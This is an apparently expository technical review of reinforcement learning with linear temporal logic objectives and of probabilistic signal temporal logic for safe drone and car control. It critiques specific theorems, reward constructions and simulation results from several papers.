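The problem already arises with GF goal, "visit the goal infinitely often". Suppose a car can enter a safe loop that reaches the goal every tenth step. Alternatively it can gamble on a road that, with probability 0.5, keeps it at the goal at every step from then on, and otherwise leads to a dead end. Only the safe loop satisfies the formula with probability one. With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.98, the two choices are worth

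safe loop: γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 4.5

gamble: 0.5 × γ / (1 − γ) = 24.5.

The learner chooses the risky option. Raising the discount factor γ doesn't help, because the value of the safe loop is at most a fifth of the value of the risky option for any γ. A larger penalty doesn't help either, because the automaton for GF goal needs no bad states, so the learner never receives a penalty, even in the dead end. The formula only requires that the car keep returning to the goal, but the reward measures how often it does.

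The proof of Theorem 1 compares policies incorrectly. It starts with an optimal policy that violates the formula and gets stuck among states with no good state, where its utility is at most zero. The next step is that a satisfying policy would have positive utility in those same states, which would contradict optimality. But a satisfying policy only has to succeed from the start. The safe policy never enters the dead end, and no policy could succeed from there, so both policies have utility zero in it and there is no contradiction. At the start, where the choice is made, the gamble has the higher utility.

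The proof also assumes that one Rabin pair fits every run of the satisfying policy. The paper's definition of success lets the pair vary from run to run, and one of the published counterexamples relies on this difference. An agent starts in a corner of a 2 by 2 grid and can rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability *p* and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − *p*. It must settle forever in either of the two cells next to the start and never enter the cell diagonally opposite. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But each pair rewards settling in only one of the two cells, so an agent that lands in the other one keeps moving to reach the rewarded cell and may enter the forbidden cell. The best policies for the two rewards succeed with probabilities 1/(2 − *p*) and 1/(1 + *p*), which are both 2/3 when *p* = 0.5.

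The theorem also wrongly states that any penalty above *w*_B\* is sufficient. The car that must visit the left lane and then settle in the right lane incurs the penalty for at least one step. Even if it can return after one step, the discounted rewards that follow total only γ/(1 − γ) times *w*_G, or 49 times at γ = 0.98. If the penalty exceeds that, the learner never makes the visit. The proof fixes the penalty first and then takes γ close enough to 1 for that penalty, so it does not support the stronger claim.

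The check on the finished policy remains valid despite these problems. For the gamble, it finds the dead end and rejects the policy. The method can therefore miss a controller that exists, but a bad one will not pass the check, provided that the learner has observed every possible transition.

### Replacing the Rabin automaton

Hahn and colleagues fixed the method in the same 2018 paper by using a different automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it makes some accepting transition infinitely often, and it has no bad states. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as FG right, which requires the car to settle in the right lane. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula because it may guess at some step that the car has settled. From then on, it accepts as long as the car stays in the right lane. The guess is an extra action, and the policy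 chooses when to take it.

They then added a final state *t* to the product. At every accepting transition, the run jumps to *t* with probability 1 − ζ, and the learner maximizes the probability of ever reaching *t*. The safe loop takes an accepting transition every ten steps, so it eventually reaches *t* with probability one, while the gamble reaches it with probability 0.5. The learner now chooses the safe loop, because how often a run takes accepting transitions no longer matters.

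Hahn and colleagues proved that for all ζ above some threshold, the best policy for reaching *t* also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies it with probability one, any ζ strictly between 0 and 1 works. This result uses a different reward to establish what Theorem 1 and the conjecture were meant to. In practice, a low ζ can still mislead the learner. If a road passes 20 accepting transitions before a dead end and ζ = 0.5, only about one run in a million misses *t*, so the learner can hardly distinguish this road from a safe one.

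They also tested the new method on versions of the two 2014 case studies. The learned policies reached a success probability of 1 on both, which a model checker with full access to the models confirmed. Their traffic model has 122 states and its automaton has 9, compared with 320 and 37 in 2014, so the result does not show whether a controller with success probability 1 existed for the original network.

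Four years later, the same group showed in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) that the Rabin version cannot work in general with any rewards that depend only on the automaton's transitions and some adjustable parameters. Suppose a car must eventually settle in one lane, and either lane will do. "Always head for the left lane" and "always head for the right lane" both succeed, so a correct reward must make both optimal. Under the usual objectives, including discounted and average reward, a policy that picks between the two at random at every step is then optimal as well, even though it keeps the car changing lanes forever.

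The result rules out using the Rabin automaton directly, but the formulas it expresses can still be used. A designer can convert the automaton into a suitable Büchi automaton whose size grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of pairs, according to Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) in *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata*. For the case of a single pair, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) had already defined the discounted return so that it reflects the Rabin condition.

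### Guarantees for a learner that does not know the probabilities

The threshold for ζ depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Discounted rewards have this problem in general. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires that a translation from formulas to rewards work for every possible set of transition probabilities, and proves that no translation to discounted rewards does, even for "eventually reach the goal". For example, if γ = 0.98 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1, a one-step gamble that succeeds with probability 0.2 has a higher discounted value (about 0.20) than a 100-step route that is certain to reach the goal (about 0.13).

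Average rewards do allow such a translation if the reward can depend on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a construction that records every transition seen so far and uses this record to identify regions where the system can satisfy the formula forever. It designates one action for each state in such a region and gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the system stays in the region and follows these actions. Every step of the safe loop then receives a reward of 1, not just the visits to the goal, so the loop's long-run average is 1 and the gamble's is 0.5. However, the reward rule has exponential size. The same paper proves that a learner can work through a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/*k* in round *k*, and that from some round on, its policy is optimal whenever the underlying learning algorithm succeeds. With probability one,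 that algorithm fails only finitely often, so eventually every policy is optimal.

No algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every LTL formula after a finite number of samples. Suppose each step on an apparently safe loop carries a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a dead end. A learner that tries 1,000 steps will almost certainly not encounter the fall, but a car that drives the loop forever will almost surely fall in. A guarantee from finitely many samples becomes possible if the learner is given additional information, such as the smallest probability of any possible transition. If that probability is 0.01, then 1,000 steps without a fall are strong evidence that the loop is safe.

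Fu and Topcu had obtained a finite guarantee of this kind months before Sadigh's paper appeared, in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014). Their algorithm also learns a model and builds a product MDP, but it maximizes the probability of success directly. With probability 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the best, and the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the size of the MDP and the automaton, 1/ε, 1/δ and a finite time horizon. But the 2024 paper on average rewards argues that this method requires knowing in advance how long a run must be for its result to come close to the long-run value.

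Shao (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, judged existing LTL learners with optimality guarantees impractical because they need too many samples and it is unclear how to set their key parameters. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, removed the need to know the smallest transition probability by guessing it. Their algorithm assumes 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, and requires greater accuracy at each stage. With probability one, it outputs only optimal policies from some stage onward. That stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so a user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it.

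Their method handles reaching a target, to which other LTL problems reduce, and it stores an estimate for every transition. Quasar, the algorithm Chang and Bansal (2026) present in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, does not need these estimates. It keeps one value for each state and action, uses no discounting, and converges to the optimal policy with probability one. For a product the size of the 2014 traffic network, Quasar would store about 47,000 values, whereas a general table of transitions would need up to 561 million entries. The shared counts used in 2014 had already reduced that number to at most 409,600.

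Quasar's guarantee applies only to MDPs in which the system must eventually reach a terminal state. Chang and Bansal note that one can convert any MDP to this form by collapsing each region where the system could stay forever into a single state. A learner that starts without a model must first discover those regions, and an agent patrolling the 5 by 5 grid can wander in one indefinitely.

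## Safe control when the safety condition is uncertain

The LTL learner worked with unknown transition probabilities, but the car's lane was always known. Sadigh and Kapoor instead consider a drone that must stay below a ceiling whose position is uncertain. The drone estimates that position in flight by sensing a grid of points around its body and training a classifier to separate free points from occupied ones. The safety condition therefore depends on an estimate that may be wrong and that changes with every reading.

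The classifier is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution over possible boundaries. Each boundary is a plane described by a vector of weights α, and a point *x* counts as free if αᵀ*x* < 0. The method starts from a prior distribution over α, rules out every α that misclassifies a sensed point, and approximates the remaining distribution by a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. This update treats every label as correct, so one false reading could rule out the true boundary.

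### Signal temporal logic and receding-horizon control

**Signal temporal logic** (STL) is a temporal logic for real-valued signals in continuous time. Its basic conditions are inequalities, and its operators have time limits. For example, G[0,10] (height < 2) requires a drone to stay below two metres for the next ten seconds, and F[0,5] (height < 0.1) requires it to come within ten centimetres of the ground at some point in the next five seconds.

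The synthesis methods for LTL need a finite list of states. The drone's state consists of 12 real numbers (position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation), and dividing each into ten ranges would give 10¹² states. **Receding-horizon control** avoids listing the states. At each step, the controller computes the short sequence of inputs that is best according to its objective and satisfies the constraints, applies the first input, and plans again from the resulting state. Vasumathi Raman and colleagues had already translated STL formulas into constraints for this kind of planning, but only for conditions without random variables.

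### Random variables in the formula

A **chance constraint** is a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability. **Probabilistic signal temporal logic** (PrSTL) is STL with chance constraints as its basic conditions:

*P*(λ_α(ξ(*t*)) < 0) > 1 − ε.

Here ξ(*t*) is the system's state and input at time *t*, α is the random variable, λ_α is a function that is negative when the condition holds, and ε is the tolerated risk. Each condition can have its own α and ε, and both can change over time. Once the controller has computed the probability, the condition is either true or false, and "and", "or" and the temporal operators combine these truth values as in STL. If α is known for certain, PrSTL reduces to STL.

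The negation of the condition above is *P*(−λ_α(ξ(*t*)) < 0) > 1 − ε, which requires confidence that the condition is false, so a condition and its negation can both fail. Suppose the drone is below the ceiling with probability 0.70 and ε = 0.05. "Below the ceiling" fails because 0.70 is less than 0.95, and its negation fails because 0.30 is too. They cannot both hold if ε is at most 0.5, because two opposite events cannot both have a probability above one half. Sadigh and Kapoor's first version allowed ε up to 1. With ε = 0.8, the drone would have satisfied both the formula and its negation, because 0.70 and 0.30 both exceed 0.2. The 2016 paper limits ε to 0.5.

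### From a probability to a safety margin

Computing such a probability usually requires an integral over all values of α. For a Gaussian α and a linear condition αᵀ*x* < 0, the integral reduces to a simple formula. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so αᵀ*x* has

mean *m* = μᵀ*x* and standard deviation *s* = √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*).

If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability that αᵀ*x* is negative is Φ(−*m*/*s*). Requiring this to exceed 1 − ε means that −*m*/*s* > Φ⁻¹(1 − ε), or

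*m* + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × *s* < 0.

The controller can therefore treat the mean as the true value if it adds a margin proportional to the standard deviation. At 95% confidence, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. With a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the left side is −1 + 0.82 = −0.18 and the condition holds. If the standard deviation is 0.7 instead, the left side is −1 + 1.15 = 0.15 and the condition fails. More readings usually reduce the standard deviation, which lets the drone fly closer to the ceiling.

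The points that satisfy this inequality form a convex set, so a solver can find the best plan efficiently. If ε were above 0.5, the margin would be negative and the set would generally not be convex.

### Convex formulas and the control loop

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the planning problem is convex if the cost is convex and the formula uses only these basic conditions, "and", and "always". These operators add constraints that must all hold, and the intersection of convex sets is convex. The theorem is stated for any hybrid dynamical system, but the proof covers only the formula, and convexity also requires linear dynamics. The controller replaces the drone's nonlinear equations of motion with a linear approximation around the drone's current state, so the plan satisfies the formula for the approximation.

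The operators "or", "eventually" and "until" make the control problem non-convex. For example, a car that must be either ahead of another car or behind it has two separate safe regions, and a position halfway between them is a collision. The controller chooses a region using variables that can only be 0 or 1. Sadigh and Kapoor use two of these variables for each part of the formula at each step. Setting the first to 1 forces that part to hold, and setting the second to 1 forces its negation to hold. Both variables can be 0 because the part and its negation can both fail to hold. The result is a mixed-integer semidefinite program, which is NP-hard in general.

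At every step, the controller:

1. linearizes the dynamics around the current state;
2. reads the sensors and updates the distribution of α;
3. rebuilds the formula's constraints from the new distribution;
4. computes the cheapest plan that satisfies them, taking recent states into account;
5. carries out the first input.

The method enforces an "always" requirement only over the fixed number of steps in the plan and assumes that it holds afterward. In the ceiling simulation, the plan covers 20 steps of 0.03 seconds, or 0.6 seconds in total. Sadigh and Kapoor do not prove that a safe plan will still exist at the next step. A drone that needs more than 0.6 seconds to stop could follow acceptable plans until it reaches a state where no acceptable plan exists.

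### Three simulations

In the first simulation, the drone takes off from (0, 0, 0) and must land at (1, 1, 0) without touching the ceiling. The objective function penalizes distance from the target and large tilt angles. From 0.1 seconds onward, the drone must be on the free side of the learned boundary with probability above 0.95.

The initial plan went through the ceiling because the drone's belief about the ceiling's position was wrong. Sadigh and Kapoor point out that the drone would have crashed if it had kept this belief. As readings came in, the drone updated its estimate of the boundary, changed its plan and reached the target. The simulation shows the value of updating, but it also shows that the guarantee has a weakness, because the 95% is a probability under the drone's own belief, and an early belief can be both confident and wrong. The printed condition also has no constant term,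 so every possible boundary must pass through the origin.

The second simulation adds the logarithm of the battery level to the state, and thrust drains the battery. The drone heads for (1, 1, −0.9), where a negative third coordinate means above the ground. It may rise above 0.1 metres in the next 0.3 seconds only if there is at least 80% confidence that its battery is above a minimum. With no uncertainty, the drone climbed towards the target. With σ = 10, it stayed below 0.1 metres whenever confidence was below 80%.

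This is an extreme value. The variance is *t*σ², so if *t* is in seconds, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 10 after one second, which corresponds to an error by a factor of about 22,000 in the battery level. The simulation therefore confirms that the constraint can restrain the drone, but it does not show how a drone with a realistic battery would fly.

In the third example, a car turns right at a red light while another car approaches. The controller assumes that the other car keeps its heading and travels at a constant speed drawn from a Gaussian distribution. At each moment, there must be one of four directions (ahead or behind along either axis) in which the cars are at least 0.4 apart with a probability of at least 0.8. The horizon is 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

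When the controller treated the other car's speed as certain, its car turned first. When the speed had a standard deviation of 0.4, its car waited for the other car to pass. The resulting uncertainty in the other car's position grows with time, reaching a standard deviation of 0.8 after two seconds. At 80% confidence, this adds about 0.67 to the required gap along the other car's path, raising it from 0.4 to about 1.07. Sadigh and Kapoor show one run for each setting and did not repeat the turn with randomly drawn speeds to count collisions.

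### What the probabilities guarantee

PrSTL applies its probabilities to each condition at each moment, not to the whole run. If a drone meets each of 20 conditions with probability exactly 0.95 and the errors are independent, the probability that it meets all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. For a requirement that lasts forever, this probability would tend to zero.

This result changes when the conditions share the same uncertainty. Suppose the turning car stays behind the other car throughout its plan. All 20 conditions then depend on the same unknown speed, and they fail only if the other car is too slow. The probability that they all hold therefore equals the probability of the condition least likely to hold. If each of the 20 conditions holds with probability 0.95 but the dependence between them is unknown, the probability that they all hold can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

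A designer who wants a 95% probability that all 20 steps together are safe, however the steps depend on one another, can divide the 5% risk equally, allowing each step 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The required margin then rises from 1.645 to about 2.81 standard deviations, and the earlier example with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would no longer pass.

PrSTL treats "or" conservatively because it requires at least one of the alternatives to be likely enough by itself. Suppose the other car is certainly far away but equally likely to be ahead or behind. A collision is impossible, but each alternative has a probability of only 0.5, so PrSTL rejects the plan at any confidence level above 0.5. The same can happen with a single Gaussian. If the gap between the cars has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, they are at least 0.4 apart with a probability of about 0.97, but "ahead" and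 "behind" each have a probability below 0.5.

### Faster planning

Sadigh and Kapoor report that every optimization took less than 2 seconds on a 2.3 GHz laptop-class processor. The drone needs a new input every 0.03 seconds and the car every 0.1 seconds. A simulation can pause while the solver works, but a real drone would need about 67 new inputs in 2 seconds, so the reported times do not show that the method can run in real time.

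In *Fast Safe Mission Plans for Autonomous Vehicles*, Dey, Sadigh and Kapoor say that solving the full problem is impractical when plans are needed in near real time. Their test is a quarter lap of a circular road with triangular obstacles. The formula contains many alternatives because staying outside a triangle means being on the outer side of at least one of its three edges, and because they approximate the road's inner boundary with a 20-sided polygon.

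They handle the known obstacles with a rapidly exploring random tree, a planner that picks random points, discards those inside obstacles and connects the rest into a tree of paths. PrSTL is then needed only for the short connections between points, which use only its convex part. This cut the time from 20.99 to 1.42 seconds when all obstacles were known, and from 16.98 to 2.13 seconds when the robot had to learn the positions of some obstacles.

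In the test with unknown obstacles, Dey and colleagues set ε = 0.5, which made it easier to fit a straight boundary to a triangle. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, this removes the safety margin, and the planner uses only the mean estimate of the boundary, however uncertain that estimate is. The paths they show avoid every obstacle, but the test does not measure how fast the method runs with a nonzero margin.

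### Two related logics

Yoo and Belta posted *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) in the same month as the first version of Sadigh and Kapoor's paper, and used the same name for a different logic. Yoo and Belta's logic assigns one probability to the whole formula, and the controller maximizes it. They multiply probabilities for "and" and "always", and compute "eventually" as one minus the product of the probabilities of failure. If a condition holds with 95% probability at each of twenty steps, the probability that it always holds is therefore computed as about 36%.

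Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent. Suppose a target is equally likely to be in either of two places and does not move. A drone that plans to look at one place ten times with a perfect camera has a 50% chance of finding it, but the formula gives 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Overlapping time windows cause a smaller error. In one of Yoo and Belta's own examples, the product is 0.964, but the exact probability is 0.969, even if observations at different times are independent. They plan to drop the independence assumption in later work.

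The planner tries three moves (straight, left and right) at each step and keeps only the ten best partial paths, so it can miss the best full path. An exhaustive search over the 70 steps of one surveillance mission would have to compare about 2.5 × 10³³ paths. Planning took 2.94 seconds on average for surveillance and 6.25 seconds for a search mission, with a maximum of 34.74 seconds, which is still shorter than the one-minute steps in these missions.

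Sadigh also worked with Jha, Raman and colleagues on *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, which presents a logic that applies a probability to a combination of conditions. The logic can require that "ahead or behind" hold with a probability of 0.8, and the car that is surely far away satisfies this requirement. It has both PrSTL's negation and an ordinary one, under which either a formula or its negation always holds. The temporal operators are still outside the probability, so the guarantee again applies to each moment separately.

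The solver is stricter than the logic because it picks one alternative for each obstacle and divides the permitted risk among the resulting conditions, as in the 20-step example. It would therefore still reject the plan in which the other car may be ahead or behind. A second procedure makes the solver somewhat less strict by moving unused risk to the conditions that constrain the plan most. In one example, this shortened the path by 6% after four rounds and 119 seconds of computation.

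Unlike Sadigh and Kapoor, Jha and colleagues checked their plans by simulating many random draws. In a map with uncertain walls, 8 of 10,000 draws violated the requirement when the permitted risk was 0.01, and none did when it was 0.001. For a car passing a lorry that might change lanes, they permitted a risk of 0.015 and measured 0.0004. The plans were much safer than required, at least when the errors follow the assumed distributions.

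### Adversaries and impossible requirements

In Chapter 8 of the dissertation, Sadigh, working with Raman, Alexandre Donzé, Richard Murray and Seshia, looks for inputs that satisfy an STL formula whatever another car does within set limits, without using probabilities. The method uses robustness, a number that is positive when a formula holds and larger when it holds by a wider margin. For "always stay more than 2 metres away", robustness is the smallest distance in metres minus 2.

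The algorithm first finds inputs that work against one possible behaviour of the other car. It then searches for the behaviour that gives those inputs the lowest robustness. If that robustness is positive, the inputs work against every behaviour. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new behaviour to its list and looks for inputs that work against every behaviour on the list. With infinitely many behaviours, the algorithm may never finish, but Sadigh proves that a version that tolerates small violations will finish if the behaviours are bounded.

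In a simulated crossing, the formula required the car to nearly stop for 2 seconds whenever the two cars were at similar distances from the junction. The car stopped after 8 seconds, let the other pass and returned to its preferred speed of 1 metre per second. This approach can be more cautious than necessary because each plan fixes all the inputs in advance and must work without reacting to the other car.

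When no plan exists, chapter 10's repair algorithm starts from a set of constraints that conflict but would be compatible if any one were removed. It then looks for the smallest changes to the formula that make a plan possible. In one example, two cars must not be inside a box around a junction at the same time, and the controlled car's acceleration must be between 1.5 and 2.5. The algorithm can shrink the box by a total of 0.33 or lower the minimum acceleration by 0.82, to 0.68. The first repair is better by the algorithm's own measure, although it weakens the rule against collisions.

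Sadigh intends the permitted repairs to exclude vacuous ones, but the algorithm produces one in another example. If a rival car starts at a speed of at least 0.5, the controlled car must reach 0.5 within 0.2 seconds. The rival starts at 0.55, and the controlled car cannot reach 0.5 in time. When the designer penalizes changes to the required speed more heavily than changes to the assumption, the algorithm raises the threshold for the rival's starting speed to 0.56. The requirement then no longer applies, so the controller satisfies it without making the car go any faster. With the penalties reversed, the algorithm lowers the required speed to 0.2.
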